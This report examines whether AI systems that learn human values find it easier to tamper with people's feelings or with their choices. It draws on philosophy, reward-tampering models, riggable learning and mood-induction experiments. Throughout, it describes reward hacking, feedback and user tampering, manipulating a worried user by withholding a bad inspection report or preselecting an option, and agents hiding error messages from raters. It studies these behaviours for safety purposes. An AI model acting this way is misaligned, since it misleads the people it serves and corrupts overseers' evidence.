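# Whether feelings or choices are easier for an AI system to tamper with

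## Feelings and choices as evidence of what a person values

Value learning means trying to have an AI system work out what people care about from evidence, instead of from rules a programmer wrote in advance. The evidence comes in two main kinds. An *affective signal* is evidence of a person's feelings, such as a facial expression, a tone of voice, a mood report or emotional wording in a message. A *choice signal* is evidence from what a person picks, buys, clicks on, continues with or prefers when she has options.

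Systems that learn from people's feelings and choices usually influence them too. A chatbot that detects relief in a user's reply also wrote the message the user is replying to, and a shopping site that learns from purchases also decides the order in which shoppers see products. *Tampering* means influencing the evidence of a person's values so that the system scores better without serving those values better. Tampering doesn't require intention, because training can reinforce whatever raised the score. No known study directly compares tampering with feelings and tampering with choices, so any answer about which is easier must rely on several kinds of partial evidence.

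### Why learn from feelings

The case for using feelings as evidence of values starts from what it means to care about something. *On Being Attached* (Wonderly, 2016) collects several philosophers' answers. For David Shoemaker, to care about a thing is to be open to emotional ups and downs that depend on how it fares. Agnieszka Jaworska describes caring as a compound of simpler emotions and desires that unfolds over time, including satisfaction when the thing does well, frustration when it does badly, anger at whoever carelessly harmed it, and a wish to help. The accounts differ in places, but Wonderly finds general agreement that caring involves emotional vulnerability to how its object fares and some desire that it should flourish. If that is right, feelings are more than a side effect of values, and a man who feels nothing whether his garden thrives or dies does not care about it, even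 if he says he does.

Bennett Helm makes this idea more exact in *Emotions and Motivation*. His example is a parent who gets angry at children for tracking mud into the house. The children are the target of the anger, and the parent evaluates them as having given offence. A clean house is what Helm calls the focus of the anger, the background thing that matters to the parent and makes the anger intelligible. Anger with that focus commits the parent to worrying about whether the floor will be clean before the dinner guests arrive, and to feeling relieved if it is and embarrassed if it isn't. Helm claims that caring about a clean house just consists in its being the focus of such a pattern of emotions and desires, provided the pattern is rationally coherent and carries over into new situations.

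A single feeling is therefore weak evidence of what a person values. The angry parent might care about the floor, obedience, or what the guests will think, and we can tell which only from the parent's later feelings. A missing feeling is also weak evidence, because on Helm's account an isolated failure to feel the expected emotion doesn't break the pattern.

The best argument for using feelings as evidence comes from Helm's *Personal Love and Intimacy*, which points out that people care about things under a description, such as "tool" or "work of art". Someone who cares about a water pitcher as a tool minds a damaged spout but not a scratch, while someone who cares about it as a work of art may not mind a leak. The owner may not know which way he cares about the pitcher until he notices that the scratches don't upset him, and he couldn't learn this from a record of the purchase.

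Feelings can also be mistaken. In an example Helm takes from the philosopher Robert Solomon, a person is angry because he believes an acquaintance stole his car, and the anger ought to disappear once he learns that the acquaintance didn't. But when a feeling conflicts with a judgement, the judgement may be the mistaken one. Someone walking down an unfamiliar street at night may tell himself that he is perfectly safe and still be afraid, and Helm thinks that if the fear persists, it may show that the judgement was wishful thinking. An AI system that always trusted stated beliefs over feelings would get that case wrong.

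Not everyone accepts that caring has to show up in feeling. Harry Frankfurt, as Wonderly reports him, identifies caring about a thing with a higher-order desire, in which the person stands behind her desire for the thing and wants that desire to last. The Stoics are an older example. Cicero wrote with approval of Anaxagoras, who calmly responded to the news of his son's death by saying he had known his child was mortal. Wonderly reads the Stoics as opposing desires that make a person suffer when they go unmet, but not a father's caring about his son. May (2024), in *Care and vulnerability*, asks whether someone could care about a thing without any sense of loss when it is under threat. If so, a person's calm is poor evidence that they don't care.

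Wonderly's main point raises the opposite problem, that strong feeling can occur without caring. She describes Olivia, a shop worker so fixated on a colleague named Tim that she sabotages his application to a distant college because she "needs him around". Her distress at the thought of his leaving is real, but it depends on her own sense of security, not on Tim's good. Wonderly calls this security-based attachment. A system that judged only by Olivia's facial expressions could easily mistake her distress for devotion.

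According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on love, Helm holds that a single emotion responds to value its object already has, while the broad pattern of a person's emotions gives the object that value. On this account, an AI system that produces one false feeling in a person corrupts the evidence of what she cares about without changing what she cares about. Reshaping the whole pattern over months would change what she cares about. The system's reading of her would then be accurate, but it would be reading cares it had helped to shape.

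### Why learn from choices

Economists call the rival approach *revealed preference*, the idea that what a person picks when she could have picked something else shows what she prefers. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, set out its assumptions that preferences exist before the act of choosing, stay largely the same across contexts, and show up under suitable measurement. The approach is attractive in practice because choices are easy to record and count, and because a purchase commits a buyer to more than a smile does.

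Developers of language models lean on the same assumption. They show people two answers to a question and ask which is better, and then, as Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, observes, they often use the Bradley–Terry model to infer how much people value each answer. That model gives every answer a hidden score $r$ and sets the chance that a person picks answer A over answer B at

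$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}.$$

Answers with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. Training infers the scores from people's choices. If people choose A 60 per cent of the time, the inferred gap $r_A - r_B$ is the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4, or about 0.41. The basic model has no term for how the answers were presented, so if people sometimes chose A because it appeared first, A's score rises as though they liked it more.

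Shirali's paper is about a different weakness, which is that people often spend time on things they do not value. He models the user as having a deliberate part, which decides whether to engage with an item, and an impulsive part, which determines how long the engagement lasts. The algorithm maximises total engagement. One of his examples is a listener who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. Suppose she listens to the singer for 20 minutes on average and to the calm music for 10. Recommending the singer then yields more listening time unless the listener refuses more than half the time, and she loses some enjoyment with each refusal. Shirali proves that this strategy benefits only users who look far enough ahead, and that the others end up aligned to the algorithm's objective. A signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to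 register disinterest, greatly reduces the foresight users need. Choice signals therefore differ in quality, since in this model the decision to start listening carries information about what the listener wants that her listening time does not.

Kanwal and Tran go further and doubt that people always have stable preferences. They cite experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which people favoured a medical treatment more when it was described by its survival rate than by its death rate. Expressed preferences also vary with whether a researcher asks people to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. Choosing also often leads people to value what they picked more and what they rejected less, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. These findings weaken the case for revealed preference most, but they also count against the affective signal, because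 mood reports are survey answers, which shift with the wording and order of questions.

Sometimes a person's choices give no sign that they care about someone. The encyclopedia entry discusses a case from David Velleman, who holds that a person can love a troublemaking relative without wanting to be with him or to help him. The entry replies that the person still has this concern for the relative, but stronger desires override it. On either view, a record of the invitations the person declined would be badly misleading about their love for him.

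### Ratings, and training on human feedback

A *rating*, such as a thumbs-up or a heart, has elements of both feeling and choice. The person gives it deliberately, but it mostly expresses a feeling. Pairwise comparisons also involve both. *Artificial Emotion* (2025), a survey of research on emotion in AI, describes training on human approval as a use of emotional cues, while Shirali treats the same kind of data as choices from which to infer a reward. Both descriptions are fair, because someone who picks the warmer of two answers has made a choice, and the feeling that the answer gave her may have settled it. This report counts the comparison as a choice signal because the person selects from options, but influencing her feelings can still affect what she selects.

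In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries actions, receives a number called the reward for each, and adjusts so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. People cannot score every answer that a language model produces during training, so developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict human feedback, and use its predictions as the reward. *Reward hacking* is scoring well on the training signal in ways that don't serve its purpose. For instance, a model might learn to write long answers because the reward model scores them highly, whether or not they help. Tampering is reward hacking that works by influencing the person who supplies the evidence.

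### Ana and the care home

Suppose Ana is deciding whether her father should move to a care home and is talking it over with an AI assistant. Her feelings will probably be mixed. The literature review *Family involvement in nursing homes* (2022) describes families who feel relieved that a relative is safe and guilty about the placement at the same time, and some people interviewed in Britain for *Experiences of moving an older parent into a care home* (2023) still felt guilty years later. Ana may also know little about the homes she is choosing from. *‘Familiarity’ as a key factor influencing rural family carers’ experience* (2013) reports that information about homes is extremely limited and often just a list.

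If the assistant learns from Ana's mood, it can raise its score by leaving out a bad inspection report on one of the homes, which relieves her worry. If it learns from which home she books, it can raise its score by putting that home at the top of the list and preselecting it, so that she gets it unless she changes something. Neither tactic helps her find a good place for her father. Comforting her with accurate information is not tampering, so if the inspectors had praised the home and the assistant told her so, her relief would be sound evidence.

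Either method can change the display or the state behind it. The display is what the system records, such as a smile or a click, and the state is the feeling or preference that the system takes the display to express. Ana might type a cheerful reply out of politeness while staying as worried as before, or leave the preselected home in place because she is tired and has no view about it. In both cases, only the display changes. When the assistant withholds the report, though, her relief may be real. It may even be reasonable, because Helm's test for a warranted emotion requires only that the situation be, or intelligibly seem to be, as the emotion presents it. The problem is that the assistant kept the report from her, and a system that read faces better would only confirm that she is relieved. Preselection can also change the state. If Ana had no firm preference, accepting the home may lead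 her to like it more afterwards.

Each method can also affect the signal the other one targets. A calmer Ana is more likely to book the home with the bad report. A preselected home may calm her, because it looks as if someone competent has already decided. In *Entangled in uncertainty* (2018), a study of family caregivers of people with dementia, several caregivers felt deep relief when a professional decided that a nursing home had become inevitable. An assistant that learns from both signals would then see relief and a booking that agree, but the same ticked box would have produced both.

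### How far, who notices, how wrong

"Easier to tamper with" runs together three questions that can have different answers.

*Manipulability* is how much a given amount of effort by the system changes a signal. In Ana's case, it is how much less she worries when the assistant omits the report, or how much more likely she is to take the home when the assistant preselects it.

*Detectability* is how likely the person, the developer or an outside auditor is to notice the influence, and it differs among them. Ana can see a ticked box if she pays attention, but she cannot see a report the assistant never showed her. An auditor with the public inspection records can find the omission by comparing them with what the assistant told Ana. A developer who watches only average satisfaction scores sees an improvement.

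A large shift in a person's feelings or choices does not always cause a large error in the system's conclusion about what the person values. Suppose that half the people in Ana's position would choose the home from a neutral list and 60 per cent choose it when it is preselected. A learner that ignores the preselection and applies the Bradley–Terry formula infers an advantage of 0.41 for the home that does not exist. A learner with an estimate of preselection's usual effect can subtract it and end up with almost no error, though the choices shifted just as far. The error from feelings also depends on how the system interprets them. A system that treats one evening's relief as proof that the home suits Ana's father will conclude far too much, but it will conclude little if it treats the relief as a single data point in a long pattern, as Helm's account recommends.

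Comparing changes in feelings with changes in choices also requires a common unit, because experimenters tend to report feelings as points on a scale and choices as percentages. Researchers usually convert both to an *effect size*, such as Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (the spread) within the groups. They usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. If one group reports an average mood of 6 out of 10, another reports 5, and the standard deviation within each is 2 points, *d* is 0.5. A standard conversion for percentages turns the shift in choices from 50 to 60 per cent into a *d* of about 0.22. In this invented example, feelings moved more than twice as far as choices. That would show that feelings are easier to manipulate only if both changes took similar effort, and it is hard to compare the effort of preselecting one box with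 that of a month of reassuring conversation.

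## Formal models of why a system would influence its evidence

The worry that a machine might manufacture evidence of human values was first raised in an argument about smiles. Researchers later built mathematical models of when a system gains by influencing the people it learns from.

### Mannequins and happiness drugs

In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard made an early proposal for teaching machines human values through feelings. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values, so that human happiness reinforced whatever the machine had just done and unhappiness discouraged it.

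Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, objected on a mailing list in 2003 that two things nobody wants would satisfy such a machine. One was "euphoride", an imaginary happiness drug. The other was a vast number of tiny manufactured mannequins, which became molecular smiley faces in later versions of the argument. A machine that builds the mannequins misclassifies them as happy people. A machine that hands out the drug correctly classifies people as happy, but it has made them happy in a way they would not have chosen.

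In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), Hibbard argued that the mannequin objection contradicts itself because it assumes an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. Yudkowsky answered in *Magical Categories* that telling two pictures apart is easy, but deciding which of them belongs in the category "smile" is hard. Suppose the training photos show smiles, frowns, cats and cars. A rule that counts molecular smiley faces as smiles and a rule that excludes them would both fit those photos perfectly. Hibbard excludes them because he knows what he wants the machine for, which the photos don't show.

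Hibbard answered the drug objection differently in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003). He wrote that an intelligent mind builds a model of the world instead of only chasing immediate rewards, and that an accurate model would connect human happiness with family, friends, freedom and enough to eat, and unhappiness with loneliness and drug addiction. He used himself as an example, saying that he loves the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but that it never occurs to him to drug her or to replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

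This reply is weaker than the one about mannequins. With a better model of the world, a machine can better predict which actions produce happiness, including actions nobody had thought of, but the reward still determines which of them it takes. Hibbard presumably cares about his wife as well as the sound of her voice, but his proposal gave the machine only the sound. Yudkowsky adds that a machine with a perfect concept of a smile would still gain by wiring people's faces into permanent smiles. While the machine was weak, it would seem to work well, because it could get smiles only by pleasing its programmers. Hibbard is still right that a machine rewarded over long periods has less reason to use tricks that soon backfire.

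Hibbard also complained that Yudkowsky's argument would count against any definition of values grounded in something observable. He meant this to defend smiles, but it also means that the argument applies to choices. If a machine learned from purchases, software that clicked "buy" would correspond to the mannequins, a box ticked in advance to the wired smile, and a campaign that made people want the product to the drug. Hibbard's own revision had the same problem. According to Yudkowsky, Hibbard proposed in 2004 that people's expressions of agreement, which are something like ratings, should correct the machine's definition of happiness. Yudkowsky replied that the machine could then manufacture expressions of agreement.

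### Drawing the incentive

A *causal influence diagram* is a drawing of a decision problem in which squares stand for the system's decisions, diamonds for its reward and circles for everything else, with arrows from causes to effects. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) use these diagrams in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* to identify which parts of the world a system could have an incentive to observe or control.

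Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, define an *instrumental goal* in the same causal terms. A system has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it is able to cause the event and the event raises the reward it receives. On the diagram, an event can be an instrumental goal only if it lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward. Ana's assistant has such a path in both versions of the example:

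$$\text{message} \to \text{Ana's worry} \to \text{tone of her reply} \to \text{reward}$$

$$\text{ticked box} \to \text{Ana's decision} \to \text{booking} \to \text{reward}$$

The two lines differ only in their labels and do not show how strong each arrow is. An arrow may have no effect at all, so, as Everitt and colleagues point out, a diagram can prove that an incentive is absent but not that one is present. It also cannot show whether Ana's worry is easier to influence than her booking.

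The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) lists three ways for a system to tamper with its reward. In *wireheading*, the system rewrites the code of its reward function. In *input tampering*, it manipulates the information that the reward function receives. In *feedback tampering*, which is the kind that concerns Ana, it influences the users whose reactions train the reward function.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate tampering with a software agent that pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area on a grid. The user wants only diamonds, but the reward function starts out favouring rocks and is corrected only if the agent visits the user. The agent can also step on squares that switch the reward for rocks or diamonds between −1 and +1. An agent that maximises its reward sets both to +1 and collects everything. The paper also mentions the computer scientist Stuart Russell's hypothesis that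 social media algorithms influence users' emotional states to generate more likes.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, classify such cases differently. A recommender's reward is often a fixed rule, such as one point per click. Influencing the user changes how the user will respond to later recommendations but doesn't change the rule, so Kasirzadeh and Evans call it transition tampering. In their example, two students click on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she is interested in politics and Bob because his friends are in the cover photos. The recommender has identical records for both, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics next. Clicks therefore depend on a hidden state that recommendations can change, and in a simulation their recommender learned to exploit this.

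The distinction matters for remedies because several proposed fixes for reward tampering assume that the hidden quantity has no effect on what happens next in the environment. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that a recommender can't meet this condition, because users' hidden interests affect what they click next, and the system's purpose is to learn from clicks.

Another remedy is to cut the path in the diagram. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call users' preferences *delicate state*, a part of the world that is hard to write a reward for and vulnerable to manipulation. They train a system only on the effects its actions have on reward without passing through the delicate state. This removes the incentive to control people's preferences, although the system may still change them by accident.

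The method seems easier to apply to choices than to feelings. A designer could hold a model of Ana's preferences fixed and give the assistant credit only for finding a home that suits those preferences. If the system learns from her mood instead, the designer would have to separate relief at good news about the home from relief at a soothing tone, because excluding her mood entirely would leave the system nothing to learn from.

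### Learning processes that a system can rig

The diagrams show where influence could pay, and a stricter question is whether a system can influence what it learns at all. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study a system that learns its reward function and pursues it at the same time. Let $h$ be the history of what the system has done and observed, $R$ a reward function it might learn, and $\mu$ a description of how the world might be. They call the learning process *uninfluenceable* if its conclusions always take the form

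$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h).$$

A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the facts of the world determine which reward function is right, and the history only helps the system find out which world it is in. A process is *unriggable* if the expected reward function is the same whatever the system does. Otherwise it is *riggable*. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the system may still be able to influence an unriggable one.

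The running example is a child choosing between two careers by asking one parent. A banker's reward is easy to earn and counts as 10, while a doctor's counts as 1. If the parents are sure to agree, asking either one reveals a fact, and the process is uninfluenceable. If instead the mother is certain to answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can pick the easier career by picking whom to ask, so the process is riggable and the child learns nothing from the answer. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the expected result is the same whichever parent the child asks. That makes the process unriggable, but whom the child asks still determines the career whenever the parents would disagree.

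An agent can still gain by tampering with an unriggable learning process, as a chess example shows. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent should get a reward when its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it gets the reward when the other side wins. Each colour still has a one-half chance of being the rewarded one, so the process is unriggable. But the agent gains by reversing the rule, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning it. Riggable processes can have worse effects. Armstrong and colleagues show that an agent may accept a certain loss by the standard of every reward function it is considering, in order to steer which of them it learns.

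Both versions of Ana's assistant are riggable if they take the evidence at face value. One can raise its estimate of how much she likes the home by choosing soothing words, and the other by ticking the box. If either version correctly allowed for these effects, its average estimate would no longer depend on which words it chose or whether it ticked the box, so it would have nothing to gain by rigging the estimate.

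Under the proposed *counterfactual* repair, the system pursues the reward function it would have learned if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. For Ana, that could mean estimating what she would have booked from a neutral list.

### When the person changes

The models so far assume that the person's values stay fixed while the evidence changes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption of fixed values. In its model, a person has a *cognitive state*, written $\theta$, that includes everything affecting how she evaluates what the AI does, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the AI's actions can move the person from one state to another.

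One of their examples is about feelings. Alice asks an assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction, and it gets more reward by soothing her worries about her health than by continually encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, although she would have been horrified by this outcome when she made the request.

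In another example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, but a recommender can turn him into someone who loves them. The first push gets a reward of −100 because Bob judges it before he has changed, and each later push gets +100 because the changed Bob judges it. If the system doesn't push, it gets zero reward from the original Bob. The total reward for pushing is therefore equal to that for not pushing after two steps, and higher from the third step on.

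To say that a system influenced someone, we need to know what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues compare the person's path through cognitive states with the path she would have followed if the system had done nothing. A training objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal for that objective alters her path.

The incentive depends on whose judgement counts:

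- Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time effectively use the person's judgement at each moment, and so reward the system for turning Bob into someone easier to please.
- Training a language model on people's verdicts after the fact resembles using the person's final judgement, which leaves even more room for influence because earlier objections count for nothing.
- Using only the initial judgement can trap people in views they would have outgrown. It can also change them, as when a man's initial ambition to be a poet leads his assistant to push him into a life that he then hates.

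The paper compares eight such objectives and finds flaws in all of them. The most cautious objective allows a policy only if every version of the person would like its results at least as much as the results of doing nothing. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets this condition.

Carroll and colleagues also clarify Hibbard's point about long-term happiness. They model a site that can show clickbait, which attracts attention now but loses users' trust later. A system that looks one step ahead chooses clickbait, while one that looks further ahead avoids it. In Bob's case, by contrast, only a system that looks at least three steps ahead gains by changing him. They also prove a result for simple cases with two cognitive states and no way back to the original one. If the changed person yields a higher average reward, influence is the best policy for any system that looks far enough ahead. Rewarding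 long-term happiness therefore discourages reassurance that Ana would resent within a month, but it could encourage a lasting change that left her content with worse care.

Since $\theta$ covers emotions and preferences together, this framework gives no reason to expect more tampering with one than with the other. The mathematics alone is also not enough to distinguish good influence from bad. According to the paper, the influence in Bob's example can look desirable if the same numbers are given a different story.

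### Raters who see only part of the outcome

A system can gain by hiding evidence even if it never changes what the person values. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses training on human feedback when the rater sees only part of what happened. In one example, an AI agent installs software and the rater judges the result from a log. The agent can redirect error messages away from the log. A rater who sees no errors may suspect that the agent hid a failed installation, or assume that it never attempted that step. If the rater isn't suspicious enough, the agent learns during training to hide the errors.

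In one model, a rater's choices between outcomes follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with each outcome's true value replaced by the value she expects it to have, given what she saw. A learner that assumes her choices reflect true value therefore learns to make outcomes look good.

Lang and colleagues prove that whenever this kind of training leads to a policy that is not truly the best, it causes *deceptive inflation*, *overjustification*, or both. In deceptive inflation, the system looks better to raters partly because they overestimate it more. In overjustification, it sacrifices real value to stop them underestimating it. The paper compares this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard she worked, leaving no time to plan the next steps. The theorem assumes that each outcome always produces the same observation.

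Both effects could appear in Ana's case. If she takes silence about inspections to mean that the inspectors found nothing wrong, the assistant gains by leaving out the bad report. If she is suspicious of silence, it may gain by giving her excessive paperwork about a good home. The model describes choices between outcomes, but the assistant influences her choice through a false belief, which would affect her mood as well as her booking.

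Knowing what raters believe helps a system learn from their feedback, but it isn't always enough. In four small tests with a simulated rater, a learner that accounted for the rater's beliefs found the best policy in three, while ordinary training found it in none. Sometimes several reward functions predict the same feedback, so even unlimited comparisons can't show which is correct. When the feedback is consistent with only one reward function, small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in what the system learns.

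### The care home in numbers

The following calculation is this report's own, and its numbers are invented. Suppose Ana's true preference for the home with the bad report is −0.5 on a *logit scale*, the scale on which the Bradley–Terry formula measures the gap between two options. At 0 she would be equally likely to take the home or the alternative, and at −0.5 she takes the home 38 per cent of the time. If ticking the home's box in advance adds 1, her score becomes +0.5 and she takes the home 62 per cent of the time. A learner trained on many such bookings that ignores the box infers that she prefers the home by +0.5, when she would usually reject it without the tick.

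The model works the same way for mood. Suppose software labels each of Ana's messages about the home as relieved or worried. With plain and complete information, her feelings about it would be −0.5 on the same scale, and 38 per cent of her messages would sound relieved. Reassurance that adds 1 to her feelings raises that share to 62 per cent, and a naive learner again infers +0.5. The result matches the one for choices only because both examples assume the same amount of influence.

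A learner that knows the push is worth 1 can subtract it and recover −0.5. If the true push is $d$ and the learner assumes $\hat{d}$, its estimate is

$$\hat{r} = r + d - \hat{d}.$$

The accuracy of the correction depends on how well the learner estimates the push. If it assumes a push of 0.7, its estimate of Ana's preference is −0.2, which understates her dislike but gets the direction right. If it assumes 0.3, the estimate is +0.2, which still indicates that she favours the home.

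### Can a learner measure the push?

Choices arguably have an advantage here. The software records whether it ticked the box, and a developer can leave the box empty for a random half of users and compare the bookings. With the numbers above, the result would be 62 per cent against 38, a push of 1. The effect of reassurance, however, depends on how worried Ana already was, how much she trusts the assistant and what she suspects about the home, none of which is logged.

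Everitt and colleagues consider a system that treats the user's true reward function as a hidden fact and infers it from her behaviour. Such a system needs a rule for how likely each behaviour is under each possible reward function. It can't learn that rule from its own data, because it never observes the true reward function, so the designer has to supply it. The usual rule assumes that people mostly choose what they value more, and it doesn't describe behaviour that the system has tampered with.

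The counterfactual repair avoids that problem but needs a harmless policy to compare with. Such a policy is easy to specify for a list of care homes, which can be shown in random order with nothing ticked. A neutral conversation with a worried daughter is much harder to specify, because saying nothing may alarm her and reading out the inspectors' findings without comment may alarm her more.

Feelings also respond to things other than values. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020) describes a way for machines to learn from unintended reactions, such as facial expressions. In its model, the person's reward function stays fixed, but her reactions change with her understanding of the task and the machine's current behavior. A learner would have to estimate both to interpret her reactions.

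But choices depend on hidden states too, as Alice and Bob's identical clicks show. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially Observed Reward-States in RLHF* (2024) models training on human feedback that depends on partly hidden internal states. It cites neuroscience evidence that such states affect how people perceive, think and act. Kanwal and Tran collect findings that hunger and arousal change how impatient people are and how they judge risks.

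Because people differ, correcting either signal for the average effect can therefore misjudge nearly everyone. Suppose, in another invented case, that half the people in Ana's position are anxious and reassurance adds 2 to their score, while the other half are calm and unaffected. Everyone's true score is −0.5. With reassurance, about 60 per cent of the group's messages sound relieved, so an experiment would estimate the effect at roughly 0.9. Subtracting 0.9 from everyone leaves the anxious people at +0.6 and the calm ones at −1.4, and both estimates are wrong by about a full point. The same arithmetic applies to a default that tired people accept and alert people ignore.

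Logs of choices are not enough to recover even the average unless someone varies the push. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for simulated users who repeatedly choose between options with unknown success rates. If two options succeed 80 and 40 per cent of the time, and a user mistakes half of her failures for successes, she experiences success rates of 90 and 70 per cent. Her choices follow exactly the same pattern as those of an accurate user whose options really succeed at those rates, so no number of recorded choices is enough to distinguish the two users. In the paper's simulations, classifiers given only the choices were right half the time, no better than guessing.

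Biechy and colleagues show that one intervention, a run of forced failures, exposes a user with confirmation bias, who discounts evidence against what she already believes. An accurate user gives up on the failing option, while a biased one keeps choosing it. In their simulations this took 16 to 27 rounds, which they consider far too disruptive for real use. The test can also fail when the user's errors don't depend on her beliefs. Varying which home is ticked by default is a much gentler intervention. If the assistant always ticks the same one, no one can tell from its records whether users chose that home because they liked it or because it was already ticked.

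An old measurement of the system's influence may also stop being accurate. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), earlier attempts to infer people's rewards while accounting for their mistakes assumed that the way people choose stays fixed. But someone who has regretted accepting a default may start checking for defaults, and someone who has caught the assistant offering false comfort may stop believing it. A learner that subtracted the influence measured last year would then overcorrect.

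Developers can also study reassurance. A chat service can store every word its assistant writes, and a developer can compare a soothing style with a plain one on random groups of users. This is harder than measuring the effect of a ticked box, because reassurance can take many forms and each may affect people differently. Influence on choices is therefore easier to measure only when it works through simple, recorded settings. If the assistant instead steers Ana's booking through conversation by leaving out the inspection report, the transcript contains no sentence for a developer to flag. Measuring the effect of the omission would require a record of the information the assistant had and didn't give her, and a comparison group of people who saw the report.

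## Laboratory experiments that change people's feelings

Psychologists who study emotion need volunteers who are sad or cheerful at a set moment, so they have spent decades developing techniques for producing moods, called *mood induction procedures*. The results show roughly how far a deliberate attempt can shift people's feelings in one short session. More recent experiments measure the same thing in conversations with chatbots.

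### Films, memories and music

Film clips are among the most effective techniques. *How effective are films in inducing positive and negative emotional states*, a meta-analysis by Fernández-Aguilar, Navarro-Bravo and colleagues (2019), combined 45 studies with 6,675 participants. Each study used cheerful, upsetting and neutral material and asked people to rate their own feelings. The baseline was how people felt after the neutral material, which was often a nature documentary or a screensaver of moving shapes. The effect sizes are Hedges' *g*, which is Cohen's *d* corrected for small samples. Ignoring the sign, *g* was 1.22 for pleasant feelings after positive clips and 1.69 for unpleasant feelings after negative ones. For arousal, meaning how stirred up people felt, it was 1.34 after positive clips and 1.77 after negative ones. The abstract gives 1.49 for unpleasant feelings, but the results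 section gives that number as the average across all measures.

If the ratings follow a bell curve, a *g* of 1.22 means that the average person after a cheerful clip felt better than about 89 per cent of people after a neutral one. This effect is several times the average usually published for nudges. The estimate is probably too high, because a statistical test suggested that studies with weak results for pleasant feelings had gone unpublished. Results also varied widely between studies. The negative clips may have looked stronger partly because volunteers arrive in a fairly good mood, which leaves less room for improvement.

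*Emotional impact of using different sensory modalities for autobiographical activation* (Fernández-Pérez, Navarro-Bravo and colleagues, 2025) pooled nine studies in which 797 people recalled events from their own lives, often prompted by a song or photograph. Before and after, participants filled in the PANAS, a questionnaire that scores positive and negative feelings separately. Recalling happy memories lowered negative feelings by 0.92 and raised positive ones by 0.70. Recalling neutral memories, which was not meant to improve mood, also lowered negative feelings, by 0.43. Nearly half of the 0.92 may therefore come from settling into the session or answering the same questions twice. This estimate is rough because the happy and neutral figures come partly from different experiments.

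Recalling happy memories seemed to work best on people the experimenters had first upset, usually with a sad film. Their negative feelings fell by 1.39, compared with 0.57 in people who started from their ordinary mood. Some of the extra drop was probably the sadness wearing off on its own. Still, the difference suggests that the feelings of someone as worried as Ana can change more than those of someone already calm.

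A single experiment with random assignment avoids some of these problems. Marcusson-Clavertz, Kjell and colleagues (2019), in *Online validation of combined mood induction procedures*, gave 445 people an eight-minute programme online. The happy version opened with "Hakuna Matata" from *The Lion King*, the sad version with Mufasa's death from the same film, and the neutral version with a documentary about magnets. Four minutes of matching music followed. Participants rated their joviality and sadness before and after the programme on an expanded form of the PANAS. Compared with the neutral groups, the happy programme raised joviality by 1.35 and the sad one raised sadness by 1.28.

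The before-and-after comparisons gave smaller figures here, 0.68 for joviality and 0.98 for sadness, although such comparisons often exaggerate an effect. One reason is that the neutral programme made people slightly less jovial, which widened the gap between the groups. The other is how that gap was converted into an effect size. On a scale from 0 to 4, joviality rose by 0.62 points after the happy programme and fell by 0.25 after the neutral one, a gap of 0.87. Marcusson-Clavertz and colleagues divided this gap by the spread in how much people's moods changed, about 0.65. Dividing it by the spread in how jovial people were to begin with, 0.86, gives an effect of about 1.0. The effect of the same eight-minute programme can therefore be reported as 0.7, 1.0 or 1.35, which is a good reason not to rank feelings above choices based on one published effect size.

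### Reassurance and reframing

*How emotional response styles of generative AI companions shape adaptive emotion regulation* (Wang, 2026) compared two ways an AI companion can respond to someone who is upset. 380 adults in China wrote about a recent disappointment or worry, then exchanged three rounds of messages with a companion built on GPT-5.5, a language model from OpenAI. The companion soothed a randomly chosen half of them, emphasised that it would be available and encouraged them to come back for comfort. It helped the rest find another way of seeing the event and choose one practical step. People found the two versions about equally warm, empathetic and helpful. On a scale from 1 to 7, negative feelings fell by 1.61 points with reassurance and by 1.67 with reframing, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

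Both falls are more than twice the spread in people's ratings, which would mean chatbots change feelings more than films do. But writing about the bad event had just raised negative feelings from about 2.3 to 4.85, and some of that rise would have worn off in a few minutes anyway. Wang had no group that waited or wrote alone. In a later task, everyone read about a new setback and wrote down, without AI, how they would deal with it. Negative feelings then fell by 0.71 points in people who had earlier received reassurance and by 0.99 in those who had received reframing. If the two tasks are comparable, people might have got about half of the original relief without the chatbot.

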